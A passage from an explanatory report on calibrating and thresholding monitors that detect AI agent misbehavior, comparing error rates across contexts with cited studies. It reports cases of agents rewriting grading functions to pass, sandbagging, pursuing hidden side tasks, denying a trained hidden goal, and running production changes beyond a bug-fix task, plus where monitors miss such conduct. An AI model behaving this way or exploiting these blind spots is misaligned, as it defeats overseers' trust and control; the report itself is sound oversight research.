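The monitor handles each type of case identically in both services, but its FPR is seven times as high in security testing. If 0.5% of security-testing cases are misbehavior, an operator that assumed the customer-support error rates would expect a precision of 59% there, when the actual precision would be 13%.

Medical tests have the same problem. Leeflang and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, reanalyzed 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies. Between the lowest and highest prevalence within a meta-analysis, sensitivity or specificity changed by 0 to 40 percentage points. The relationship with prevalence was statistically significant in eight of the 23. Specificity tended to be lower, and the FPR therefore higher, where disease was more common, but sensitivity showed no consistent pattern.

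Leeflang and colleagues attribute these changes to factors that affect both prevalence and accuracy, such as the kinds of patients tested, so prevalence itself probably doesn't cause them. For example, patients referred to a hospital by family doctors are more likely to have the disease, and those who don't have it are more likely to have something that resembles it. Security services may differ from customer support in the same way, with more misuse and more innocent requests that look like misuse. But most of the 23 meta-analyses showed no significant relationship, so an operator can't predict a monitor's FPR from the base rate alone.

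For AI monitors, the clearest evidence that the TPR varies between contexts comes from differences between types of misbehavior. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated METR's tests with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Every model caught one case of reward hacking in which an agent had rewritten the function that graded its work so that every submission passed. At an FPR of 5%, the strongest model caught nearly all the reward hacking but only about 80% of the sandbagging. If "nearly all" means 98%, that model's TPR would be about 96% in a context where 90% of the misbehavior is reward hacking and the rest is sandbagging, and about 82% if those proportions were reversed.

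Hall and Thompson also tested how well models catch risky behavior by agents working for real users. They concluded that trying to catch every problem produces more false alarms. They consider it infeasible to catch nearly all misbehavior with the models they tested, but find the models extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. But estimates corrected for a monitor's errors are reliable only when misbehavior is fairly common.

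Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts when Hall and Thompson used a prompt close to METR's original. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that monitors reached through commercial services performed worse because the services blocked many requests. Treating a refusal as a clearance lowers the TPR, and treating it as a flag raises the FPR. Refusals are probably most common in contexts that involve security or biology, so either choice could widen the gap in error rates between contexts.

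The AutoMonitor-Bench results also vary by type of misbehavior. Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,172 samples about safety and permission violations, 962 about sycophancy and bias, and 876 about specification gaming, which means exploiting a loophole in the task. The monitors missed the fewest safety violations. When the prompt asked them to quote evidence, they missed even fewer but raised many more false alarms. They often missed sycophancy, where a misleading cue had led a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one, but rarely raised false alarms about it. For specification gaming, both error rates were moderate on average and varied widely between monitors.

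Even these differences may understate the problem. To get labels they could verify, Yang and colleagues kept a case of specification gaming only if two experts agreed on it and they could construct a clear benign counterpart. Deployment traffic also contains cases on which experts would disagree.

Training a monitor on one type of misbehavior can make it worse at detecting another. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on safety violations in code. Its miss rate for safety violations fell from 59% to zero, with a false positive rate of 3%, but its miss rate for specification gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%. Training on sycophancy in question answering lowered the miss rate for almost every type of misbehavior, but only because the model flagged so much, with false positive rates from 64% to 93%. After training on all the data together, the model still missed 70%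 of specification gaming. A developer that tested the code-trained monitor only on safety violations would not discover that it misses most specification gaming.

### Transfer from training data to agent tasks

The FIBS probes provide some evidence in the other direction. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained them mostly on simple, artificial conversations, then tested them on agents doing long tasks with software tools. In some runs, they also told the agent to carry out a hidden side task. The test used 700 runs in SHADE-Arena and 3,140 in BashArena, two sets of simulated work environments. The best probes reached AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0%, respectively, slightly above the 97.7% and 97.6% of the best text monitors that saw only the agents' actions.

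The ranking therefore transferred very well to new tasks. The test couldn't show whether a threshold would transfer, because Hollinsworth and colleagues chose each threshold using the test data. They set it at the score that 1% of the benign steps exceeded, which fixed the FPR at 1%. An operator has to choose a threshold before seeing the traffic, and if benign cases in that traffic score higher than the ones used to set the threshold, the FPR will be higher too.

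The probes also needed some adjustment between environments. They read the model's activations after a follow-up question, which in SHADE-Arena was whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. That question caused false positives in BashArena's longer runs, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task instead. An operator usually won't know in advance what to ask about. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments.

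In another of their experiments, the measured TPR changed when only the user's tier in the system prompt changed. They trained a model to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny having this goal. When the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer, the probe flagged 94% of the denials at an FPR of 2%. When it identified a free user, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. But the model was trained to behave normally with free users, and the researchers suggest that it may not believe it has the goal in that setting. If so, its denials to free users are honest and should not be flagged. An operator that labeled every denial a lie would record a large gap in TPR between the two tiers that could come entirely from the labeling.

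### Equalized odds when case mixes differ

When a monitor violates equalized odds, the operator can use standardization, a method from epidemiology, to find out how much of the gap in error rates comes from the case mix. The operator measures the error rates for each type of case in each context, then applies them to one common mix. In the example of customer support and security testing, the standardized rates would be identical, so the case mix explains the whole sevenfold gap in FPR.

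Conversely, equal rates on a shared test set can hide unequal rates in use. Suppose the developer tests the same monitor on a set in which half the benign cases are hard and half the misbehavior is obvious. On this set, the monitor will have an FPR of 2.6% and a TPR of 72.5% whichever service it is meant for. Its rates in use would differ from these and between the two services.

An operator can adjust the FPR from a test set fairly easily, because a random sample of a context's traffic shows which types of benign case occur there and how often. The TPR is harder to adjust, because the operator can't see the full mix of misbehavior. Flagged cases are misleading because they overrepresent the types the monitor catches best. In security testing, obvious cases make up 30% of all misbehavior but 45% of the misbehavior the monitor catches. If the operator used the mix among caught cases, they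 would estimate a TPR of 70% instead of 64%.

An operator can therefore use live traffic to check whether FPRs are equal, but can seldom do the same for TPRs where misbehavior is rare. Suppose two contexts both have B's base rate of 0.1%, and the monitor catches 90% of misbehavior in the first and 80% in the second. The second context then has twice as many misses per case as the first. The operator would need to review about 230,000 randomly chosen unflagged cases in each context to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

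## Making a score mean the same thing in every context

An operator often can't measure how much misbehavior a monitor misses in each context, but it can aim for the more modest goal of calibration, which means that a score of 30% corresponds to a 30% chance of misbehavior in every context. The operator can check calibration directly for high scores. If contexts differ only in their base rates, a simple multiplication converts a score calibrated in one context into one calibrated in another. But even a score that is calibrated in every context can fail to reflect evidence that would clear innocent users.

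### Checking scores against reviewed outcomes

To check calibration in a context, the operator sorts cases into bins by score and has reviewers label some from each bin. It then compares each bin's average score with the share of labeled cases that were misbehavior. A reliability diagram plots these shares against the average scores, and a calibrated monitor's points lie on the diagonal. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a bin's score and its share of misbehavior, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

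When misbehavior is rare, the high-score bins are nearly empty. Suppose the operator wants 100 labeled cases in each of the five bins between 50% and 100%, which keeps the margin of error in each bin to at most ten percentage points. If the monitor is calibrated, about 375 of those 500 cases are misbehavior. In context B (base rate 0.1%), a random sample would need at least 375,000 cases to contain that many.

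The 2021 survey *Classifier Calibration* describes an alternative in which every bin holds the same number of cases. With ten such bins in B, the top one would hold a tenth of all traffic. At most 1% of the cases in that bin could be misbehavior, so the few alarming cases would be grouped with many ordinary ones.

Even a balanced test set can be too small to measure calibration well. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) plotted reliability diagrams for probes that detect conversations where a bad answer could do serious harm. Calibration varied between datasets, and the probes' scores were mostly too low. One of the worst curves was for a set of medical dialogues with only 86 test cases, and McKenzie and colleagues attributed this to the small number of cases in each bin.

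The solution is again stratified sampling. Reviewers label 100 cases from each bin, even if few cases in the traffic fall in that bin. Checking the lowest bin still takes a lot of labeling, for the same reason that counting misses does.

A monitor can have a low ECE even when its high scores, where errors matter most, are badly wrong. The example monitor (TPR 90%, FPR 1%) flags 1.09% of the cases in B, and 8.3% of those flags are correct. If it scored every flagged case 95% and every other case correctly, its ECE would be only about 0.009, because nearly all cases are in the lowest bin. The lowest average ECE among the safety classifiers tested in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) was 0.0875, almost ten times as high. Operators should therefore check the gap between predicted and actual misbehavior rates separately in each high-score bin.

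### Overconfidence

Language models used as monitors tend to give scores that are too extreme. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and found all six overconfident. Hu corrected the scores with temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of a score's odds by a constant fitted to labeled data. The constant ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 across the models. Dividing by 2.7 turns a score of 99% into 85%, and dividing by 9.0 turns it into 62%. On items not used for fitting, temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It didn't change any verdicts or the ranking of cases by confidence.

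A model's ECE also depends on the base rate. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of benign content, had an ECE of 0.37 overall but 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on benign ones. In a context where almost everything is benign, its ECE would be close to 0.73. OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.31 on harmful items and 0.06 on benign ones, so it would look well calibrated in the same context even though it missed 54% of harmful content.

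Easy cases can hide overconfidence too. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes to estimate the chance that a model judge had correctly picked the better of two answers. On questions with verifiable answers, the probe for one large Llama judge had an ECE of 0.025, compared with 0.131 for the judge's stated confidence. On an easier dataset, stated confidence had the lower ECE, at 0.045 compared with 0.067 for the probe. The judges were right so often on that dataset that claiming near-certainty added little to their calibration error. An operator that checked calibration only in an easy context would miss overconfidence in the same way.

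### Adjusting a score for a new base rate

Developers usually calibrate monitors on test data with far more misbehavior than real traffic. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the rule for converting such scores. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = old odds × (odds of misbehavior in the new context) / (odds of misbehavior in the test data)

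An operator can adjust a monitor's score for a new base rate using Bayes' rule in odds form. The operator divides the odds implied by the score by the old base-rate odds, which leaves only the evidence in the case, and then multiplies the result by the new base-rate odds.

On data that is half misbehavior, the base-rate odds are 1, and a score of 0.95 has odds of 19. In context A (base rate 2%), the base-rate odds are 1 to 49, so the adjusted odds are 19/49 and the adjusted score is 28%. In context B (base rate 0.1%), the adjusted odds are 19/999 and the adjusted score is 1.9%.

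| Score on half-and-half data | Context A | Context B | Context C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 28% | 1.9% | 0.02% |
| 0.99 | 67% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.999 | 95% | 50% | 1% |

In B, a score of 0.99 means a 9% chance of misbehavior, and 0.999 means a 50% chance. Few test sets can verify scores that precisely. To be confident that more than 99% of cases scored 0.999 are misbehavior, a developer would need about 300 such cases with no benign ones among them.

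The rule also assumes that the original scores are calibrated. If a monitor needed the mildest correction in Hu's study, a raw score of 0.95 would correspond to a probability of 0.75 on balanced data, and the adjusted score in A would be 5.7% instead of 28%. The operator therefore needs to correct overconfidence before adjusting for the base rate.

If the new base rate is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the scores. They adjust the scores using a guessed base rate, take the average adjusted score as the next guess, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. They tested this on artificial data with a neural network trained on equal classes. When the true rate was 20%, the average estimate was 21.4%. When the true rate was 10%, the average estimate was 14.7%, compared with 18.1% from a correction based on the classifier's error rates, like the Rogan–Gladen method. Even 10%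 is five times the base rate in A, so where misbehavior is rare, an operator would do better to use a base rate from a labeled sample.

### When more than the base rate has changed

The adjustment is exact only if benign cases and misbehavior in the new context each resemble those in the test data. Saerens and colleagues consider this natural when researchers choose test cases by their labels alone, but builders of monitoring datasets often use other criteria too. For example, McKenzie and colleagues discarded conversations whose stakes were ambiguous, which a deployed monitor still has to score. What counts as misbehavior can also differ between contexts, as when one company forbids a command that another allows.

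Reviewed cases can reveal the problem. If only the base rate has changed, the odds that reviewers find in each bin, divided by the odds of the original score, should give the same ratio throughout. In A, that ratio should be 1/49. Suppose reviewers there found the following:

| Original score | Expected misbehavior | Misbehavior found | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7.5% | 7% | 1/53 |
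| 0.95 | 28% | 12% | 1/139 |
| 0.99 | 67% | 20% | 1/396 |

The ratio falls as the score rises, which suggests that A contains many benign cases that look like misbehavior. No change to the assumed base rate would fix all three rows, so the operator needs to recalibrate on labeled cases from A.

A constant ratio of the wrong size points to a different problem, in which the adjustment itself causes the miscalibration. In the earlier example of a security service, 5,000 conversations scored 20% and the base rate was 1.8%. If a million trivially harmless requests also arrived, the base rate would fall to about 0.17%, and the rule would cut the 20% scores to about 2%. But those 5,000 conversations would be unchanged, and reviewers would still find misbehavior in a fifth of them.

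Where misbehavior is very rare, an operator can check the assumption for benign cases without any labels. Suppose 0.3% of benign test cases score above 0.95, but 3% of the traffic in B does. If misbehavior makes up only 0.1% of that traffic, it can't explain the difference, so benign cases in B must score above 0.95 more often than those in the test set. The operator can't check the assumption for misbehavior this way, because there is too little of it to noticeably change the distribution of scores.

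### Severity scores for coding agents

Some monitors output a probability, while others rate severity. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the monitor's score is the probability that a transcript should be flagged. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) studies scores that rate the seriousness of an agent's conduct from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic, irreversible harm).

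Apollo, an AI safety organization, had 16 language models grade 2,904 records of coding-agent sessions. An editing model had inserted five types of failure into real sessions: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions, and broader safety and security problems. Apollo compared each model's scores with reference scores using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, and the average distance in points.

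Models differed systematically in how severely they scored misbehavior, with Gemini 2.5 Flash tending to score high and Claude models tending to score low. In one session, an agent asked only to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. The reference score was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2, Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 5 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. An operator that sent every session scored 7 or higher to a reviewer would catch this case with GPT-5.5 and miss it with either Claude model.

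Adding a constant to a lenient model's scores wouldn't fully solve this, because some models score minor problems too high and serious ones too low. Accuracy also depended on the type of failure, and a single model's average error could differ by as much as 0.9 points between types. Almost every model did best on unwanted deletions, and most did worst on ignored instructions. Scores would therefore be less reliable in a context where agents often ignore instructions than in one where they mostly make unwanted deletions, even with the same model and scale.

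Averaging scores from different companies' models helped slightly. Opus 4.8 had the highest rank correlation of any single model, at 0.90. Adding GPT-5.5 raised this to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. The lowest average error fell from 0.90 points for one model to 0.82 for three. These gains are probably overstated, since Apollo chose the best combinations using the same data it tested them on. Averaging repeated runs of one model helped less, because it reduces random variation but not the model's bias.

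Apollo's most important caveat is that models also produced the reference scores. A multi-step pipeline assigned these scores using information about which failure had been inserted, and Apollo refined the pipeline until it matched staff judgment in 99 of 100 cases checked by hand. A model could still do well by sharing the pipeline's biases. Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 had a rank correlation of 0.93 with each other, higher than any model had with the reference, so agreement between models is weak evidence that their scores are correct.

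In this study, "calibration" means agreement with a severity rubric, so a calibrated score doesn't tell an operator how likely misbehavior is. A 2% chance that an agent destroyed a database and a 98% chance that it skipped a minor instruction might both get a middling score. An operator also can't apply the base-rate adjustment to a severity score of 8, because the score isn't a probability that can be converted to odds. The operator would first have to measure, within a given context, the share of cases scored 8 that reviewers confirm as serious. That share is a probability, and it depends on the context's base rate. It may also change if the operator edits the prompt. Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) found that the most important parts of the prompt were the scoring rubric, the worked example and the instructions on how to reason.

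### Calibrated scores that ignore evidence

The bank that scored loan applicants only by neighborhood had calibrated scores but could still turn away people who would repay. A calibrated monitor can likewise flag innocent users if it ignores relevant information. The security service has 5,000 conversations scored 20%, and 1,000 of them are misbehavior. Suppose that in half of the 5,000 the user has uploaded a signed agreement to test the system in question, and that only 2% of that half are misbehavior, compared with 38% of the other half. A monitor that used the agreements would score the two halves 2% and 38%, and it would also be calibrated. With a threshold of 10%, the monitor that ignores the agreements flags all 5,000 conversations. The monitor that uses them flags 2,500, still catches 950 of the 1,000 cases of misbehavior, and avoids flagging 2,450 innocent users.

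Checking calibration among users with signed agreements would reveal the difference, which a check across the whole service would miss. The cruder monitor gives these users a score of 20%, when the correct figure is 2%.

### Calibration for many overlapping groups

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, generalized this check into a requirement they call multicalibration. The operator specifies a collection of groups, which may overlap, and the score must be calibrated within a set tolerance in each one. Any simple rule that can be applied to the data can define a group, such as "writes in Portuguese" or "has a signed agreement and asks about malware". They strengthened calibration in this way instead of requiring equal error rates, which generally conflict with calibration.

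Their algorithm looks for a group and a score level where the average score is wrong, shifts those scores to correct it, and repeats until no such group remains. It has to repeat because, as *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) notes, a correction for one group can undo the correction for another that overlaps with it. If an operator lowers the scores of Portuguese conversations and then raises those of security researchers, the scores of Portuguese-speaking researchers rise too, which makes the average Portuguese score wrong again.

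Unlike equalizing error rates, multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that an operator can make any existing score multicalibrated with hardly any increase in its average squared error. But the method only works for groups that can be identified from the data. If the monitor's input doesn't include the signed agreements, it can't distinguish users who have them from those who don't.

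The main drawback is the amount of labeled data required. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proved that halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many labels if the number of groups can grow as the permitted error shrinks, compared with four times for ordinary calibration. For a small, fixed set of groups, the factor stays at four. Rare misbehavior increases the number of labels needed because the permitted error has to be smaller than the base rate. With a permitted error of one percentage point, a monitor could pass by giving every case in B a score of zero. A random sample of 15,000 cases from B contains about 15 cases of misbehavior, and a group that makes up 5% of traffic would have fewer than one of them on average.

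Meta uses multicalibration on a large scale. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's engineers struggled to define the groups they wanted to protect, so its method takes a list of features, such as country and age, and uses decision trees to find combinations where the scores are wrong. In live tests, the method significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits one curve to all scores, on 24 of 27 models.

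Rare positives were also a problem for Tax and colleagues, because a group of low-scoring cases may contain no positives by chance, and the trees would then push its scores toward zero. To prevent this, the method creates a group only if the sum of p × (1 − p) over its cases, where p is the current score, reaches a minimum, which they set at 20. A group needs 80 cases to reach it if they are all scored 50%, but about 20,000 if they are all scored 0.1%. The method can make scores worse if the relationship between features and outcomes later changes, as it might when misusers adapt.

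Multicalibration is most practical among the cases a monitor flags. If reviewers in context B labeled 5,000 randomly chosen flags, they would find about 413 cases of misbehavior. A group with 5% of the flags would have 250 of them, enough to estimate its precision to within about 3.4 percentage points if the true value were the expected 8.3%. That could reveal a group whose flags are almost all false, but not a modest difference. In context C, 5,000 randomly chosen flags would include only four or five cases of misbehavior across all groups.

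## Choosing a threshold for each context

With calibrated scores, an operator knows roughly how likely each case is to be misbehavior, but it still has to decide how high a probability justifies a flag. Developers and researchers have used or proposed several rules for this. Each rule keeps one quantity equal across contexts and lets the others vary:

| Rule | Equal in every context | Free to vary | What the operator needs |
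|---|---|---|---|
| One probability threshold | The risk at which a case gets a flag | TPR, FPR, precision | Calibrated scores |
| Equal FPR | The chance that a benign case gets a flag | TPR, precision | Scores of benign cases |
| Equal TPR | The chance that misbehavior gets a flag | FPR, precision | Scores of known misbehavior |
| Equal share flagged | The number of flags per case | TPR, FPR, precision | Unlabeled traffic |
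| Equal precision | The share of flags that are correct | TPR, FPR | Reviewed flags |
| Shared review budget | The chance that one more review finds misbehavior | TPR, FPR, number of reviews | Calibrated scores, review capacity |

If contexts differ only in their base rates, matching the FPR across contexts gives the same threshold as matching the TPR. The two methods give different thresholds when benign cases or misbehavior look different from one context to the next.

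### Thresholds set by a false-positive rate

Researchers mostly fix the FPR, because they can do so with benign cases alone. In experiments from January 2026, METR gave agents a main task and, in some runs, a hidden side task as well. For each pairing of agent and monitor, it set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of the innocent runs, those with only a main task. In one pairing with GPT-5 as the monitor, the threshold was a stated probability of only 12%. METR chose 5% because it was fairly low but didn't require a huge number of innocent runs. But with 120 innocent runs, only about six determine the threshold. Allowing for the resulting uncertainty widened some of METR's confidence intervals from 10 percentage points or less to about 50.

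Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, allow an FPR of up to 10% and look for the threshold that catches the most misuse within that limit. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* also uses 10%, but lets operators change the figure. Such rates are convenient for comparing monitors but far too high for most deployments. At an FPR of 5%, even a monitor that caught all the misbehavior in context B (base rate 0.1%) would have a precision of only 2%.

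Pramod and colleagues argue that, in practice, review capacity determines the limit on the false positive rate (FPR). But some monitors can't reach a low FPR at any useful threshold. Pramod and colleagues built one that gave its highest possible score to about a quarter of benign transcripts, so its operator would have to flag at least that quarter or flag nothing.

A low FPR also takes many benign cases to verify. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent benign cases. The chance that more than a share α of all benign cases score higher still is (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep that chance below 5%, the operator needs

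m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives this formula and uses it to show that an FPR limit of 5% requires at least 59 benign cases. By the same formula, a limit of 1% requires 299, and a limit of 0.01% requires about 30,000. One of Gao's test sets had only 23 independent benign cases, too few to guarantee even a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold for it.

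Conformal risk control, a statistical method for choosing thresholds, needs fewer cases because it gives a weaker guarantee. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to monitors that read a model's output as the model writes it. With n benign calibration cases, the operator picks the most sensitive threshold at which

(false flags + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

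With 999 benign cases and a 1% limit on the false positive rate (FPR), the threshold can allow up to nine false flags. The FPR then stays within the limit on average over possible calibration samples, though it may exceed the limit for any particular sample. This average guarantee needs only 99 benign cases for a 1% limit, compared with 299 for a guarantee with 95% confidence. Schirmer and colleagues also describe the stricter 95% guarantee, which they recommend when exceeding the limit would have serious consequences and there is enough data.

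Both guarantees assume that deployment traffic resembles the calibration data. Gao tested monitors that read an agent's activations to predict whether it would follow malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. Thresholds intended for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases. An operator should therefore set a new threshold for each context and check the actual flag rate soon after launch.

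Holding the FPR equal also doesn't determine how much misbehavior the monitor catches. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* reports that, with the FPR limited to 20%, the monitor by Schirmer and colleagues caught 99.5% of harmful outputs on one dataset and 32% on another. Part of the gap arises because the scores for the first dataset came from a model trained for that task, while those for the second came from a general-purpose safety classifier.

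### A threshold derived from costs

An operator can instead start from the harm that each error does. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. If a case has probability p of being misbehavior, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not flagging it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This is the same rule as Corbett-Davies and Goel's c/b, because their b is the benefit of preventing a crime before subtracting the harm c of detention. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version in which correct verdicts also have a value. For each kind of case, only the difference in value between the right and the wrong verdict matters.

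If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a 1/101 probability of misbehavior, or about 0.99%. The operator would then flag cases that are almost certainly benign, because it would rather raise 99 false alarms than miss one case of misbehavior.

To reach the threshold, a case's contents must multiply the odds of misbehavior by at least

C_FP/C_FN × (1 − π)/π

With the 100-to-1 cost ratio, the minimum factor for flagging a transcript is 1,000 in context C (base rate 0.001%), 10 in B (0.1%) and 0.49 in A (2%). A factor below 1 means the contents are evidence of innocence. Because misbehavior is common in A, the operator would flag some transcripts there that look slightly more innocent than guilty.

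### One probability threshold compared with equal false-positive rates

We can turn these factors into error rates if we assume that the raw scores of benign cases follow a normal distribution and that the scores of misbehavior follow the same distribution shifted up by 3.608 standard deviations. A cutoff 2.326 standard deviations above the benign average then gives an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 90%, like the example monitor. A score s standard deviations above the benign average multiplies the odds of misbehavior by exp(3.608s − 6.509), so the probability threshold of 0.99% corresponds to a cutoff of 1.61 in A, 2.44 in B and 3.72 in C.

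The next table compares that rule with using a 1% FPR in every context, for a million cases in each. The last column totals the errors, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 100.

| Context | Rule | TPR | FPR | Missed | False flags | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One probability threshold | 97.7% | 5.4% | 453 | 53,000 | 27% | 98,000 |
| A | Equal FPR | 90% | 1% | 2,000 | 9,800 | 65% | 210,000 |
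| B | One probability threshold | 87.8% | 0.73% | 122 | 7,300 | 11% | 19,500 |
| B | Equal FPR | 90% | 1% | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 20,000 |
| C | One probability threshold | 45.6% | 0.01% | 5 | 100 | 4.4% | 640 |
| C | Equal FPR | 90% | 1% | 1 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 10,100 |

Using one standard of evidence in all three contexts leads to very unequal error rates. The monitor is about 540 times as likely to flag a benign case in A as one in C, and about 24 times as likely to miss misbehavior in C as in A. The monitor and the harm from each type of error are the same in every context, so these gaps come entirely from the base rates, which makes them an example of infra-marginality.

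In total, the single probability threshold costs about 118,000 and the equal-FPR rule about 240,000. Part of the difference arises because 1% is a poor FPR for A, but even the best common FPR, about 2.9%, would cost 178,000, about 50% more than the probability threshold. In B the two rules hardly differ, since an FPR of 1% is close to the best choice there. The probability threshold reduces the total cost by catching more misbehavior in A and flagging much less in C.

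The figures for C depend heavily on the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution. Extreme scores may be more common among real benign cases than that assumption predicts. An operator would need about 30,000 benign cases to verify an FPR of 0.01%.

### Fixed flag rates, equal precision and shared budgets

Without any labels, an operator can fix the share of traffic that a monitor flags, for example by raising the threshold until it flags 0.1% of cases. The flag rate is a practical constraint even for operators that choose thresholds by another rule. Anthropic's earlier classifiers for blocking misuse refused 0.38% of production traffic, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that this refusal rate, along with the computation it required, limited how far the system could be deployed. A threshold set to a fixed flag rate is noisy when it is estimated from a small sample.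 With 3,000 cases and a flag rate of 0.1%, the three highest-scoring cases determine the threshold.

The next table applies this rule and two others to the same normal distributions. Each cell gives the TPR, then the FPR.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 0.1% of traffic | 5%, under 0.001% | 60%, 0.04% | 70%, 0.1% |
| Precision of 50% | 94%, 1.9% | 65%, 0.07% | 14%, 0.0001% |
| 10,000 reviews shared across all three | 48%, 0.01% | 19%, under 0.001% | 2%, under 0.001% |

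If every context has the same flag rate, TPR is lowest where misbehavior is most common. Context A has 20,000 cases of misbehavior per million, but a flag rate of 0.1% allows only 1,000 flags, so even a perfect monitor can't catch more than 5% of the cases. In context C, reviewers read about 1,000 flags to find seven cases.

Requiring equal precision in every context has the opposite effect. For half its flags in C to be correct, the monitor can flag only the most blatant misbehavior. The rule gives reviewers in every context the same share of false alarms among the flags they review, which may help keep them attentive, as Axelsson hoped. But it sets a standard for the average flag, and whether to flag one more case depends on that case's own risk, which may be much lower.

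When contexts share a review budget, each review goes to the unreviewed case most likely to be misbehavior, regardless of its context. This again applies a single probability threshold to every context, but staffing determines the threshold instead of costs. With 10,000 reviews for the three million cases, the threshold is about 94%. A receives about 9,800 reviews, B about 200, and C usually none. The next case in line would also have about a 94% chance of being misbehavior, so if costs would justify a flag at 1%, there is a strong reason to hire more reviewers.

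Actual review capacity can be much smaller. Anthropic's researchers manually review about 50 internal agent transcripts a week, after an automated second stage filters out false positives, according to the website rud.is (2026), which summarized the company's August 2026 risk report.

### When the costs of errors differ

The worked example treated a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm in every context, but this ratio varies a great deal between contexts. Misbehavior by an agent that can change production systems may do far more damage than misbehavior in a chat window. If a miss in C were 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the probability threshold there would fall from 0.99% to 0.01%. The monitor would then have a TPR of 88% and an FPR of 0.73%, the same as in B, because the hundredfold increase in the ratio offsets the hundredfold lower base rate in C.

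The harm from a false alarm also varies by context. If false alarms in a public service are five times as harmful as those in the example, the threshold rises from 0.99% to 4.8%.

Severity also varies within a context, so an operator can set a lower threshold for more serious misbehavior. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, describes how OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents sorts its alerts by severity and sends the moderate ones to human reviewers.

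*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) gives the weights that Google DeepMind researchers used to set a threshold for probes they trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The threshold minimizes a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic and 5 for missed attacks. The score used on test data adds a weight of 2 for false alarms on benign security requests. The researchers say they almost never want to flag ordinary prompts, but find it acceptable to flag a harmless security question occasionally. In tests on short prompts, their selected probe had an FPR of 0.7% on ordinary traffic and 6.7% on benign security requests.

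These weights apply to error rates, not to individual errors, so how bad they imply a miss is, relative to a false alarm, depends on the base rate. Giving the FPR ten times the weight of the miss rate is right if a miss is (1 − π)/(10π) times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is about 5 in A, 100 in B and 10,000 in C. A developer that copied the weights from one service to another would therefore change its implied judgment of how bad a miss is, probably without noticing.

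The low weight for security requests is ambiguous. If such requests are 25 times rarer than ordinary ones, a weight of 2 instead of 50 means that every false alarm counts as equally harmful. If they are only five times rarer, it means that a false alarm on a security researcher counts as a fifth as harmful as one on anybody else. An operator can avoid this ambiguity by recording how harmful each error is and multiplying by frequency as a separate step. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that operators document how many false positives and false negatives they will tolerate, and recalibrate their thresholds regularly and after major system changes.

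### When the base rate is uncertain

The cost rule requires calibrated probabilities, which require a base rate. Operators often know the base rate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred. One option is to minimize the worst-case cost over every possible base rate from 0 to 100%. In the example, this means lowering the threshold until the FPR is 100 times the miss rate, which happens at a TPR of 99.8% and an FPR of 22%. Flagging 22% of benign traffic makes little sense when the operator already knows that misbehavior is rare.

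It makes more sense to consider only plausible base rates. Suppose the operator of a new service believes that between 0.01% and 1% of cases are misbehavior. The table shows the cost per million cases of three thresholds, again using the normal distributions and the 100-to-1 cost ratio:

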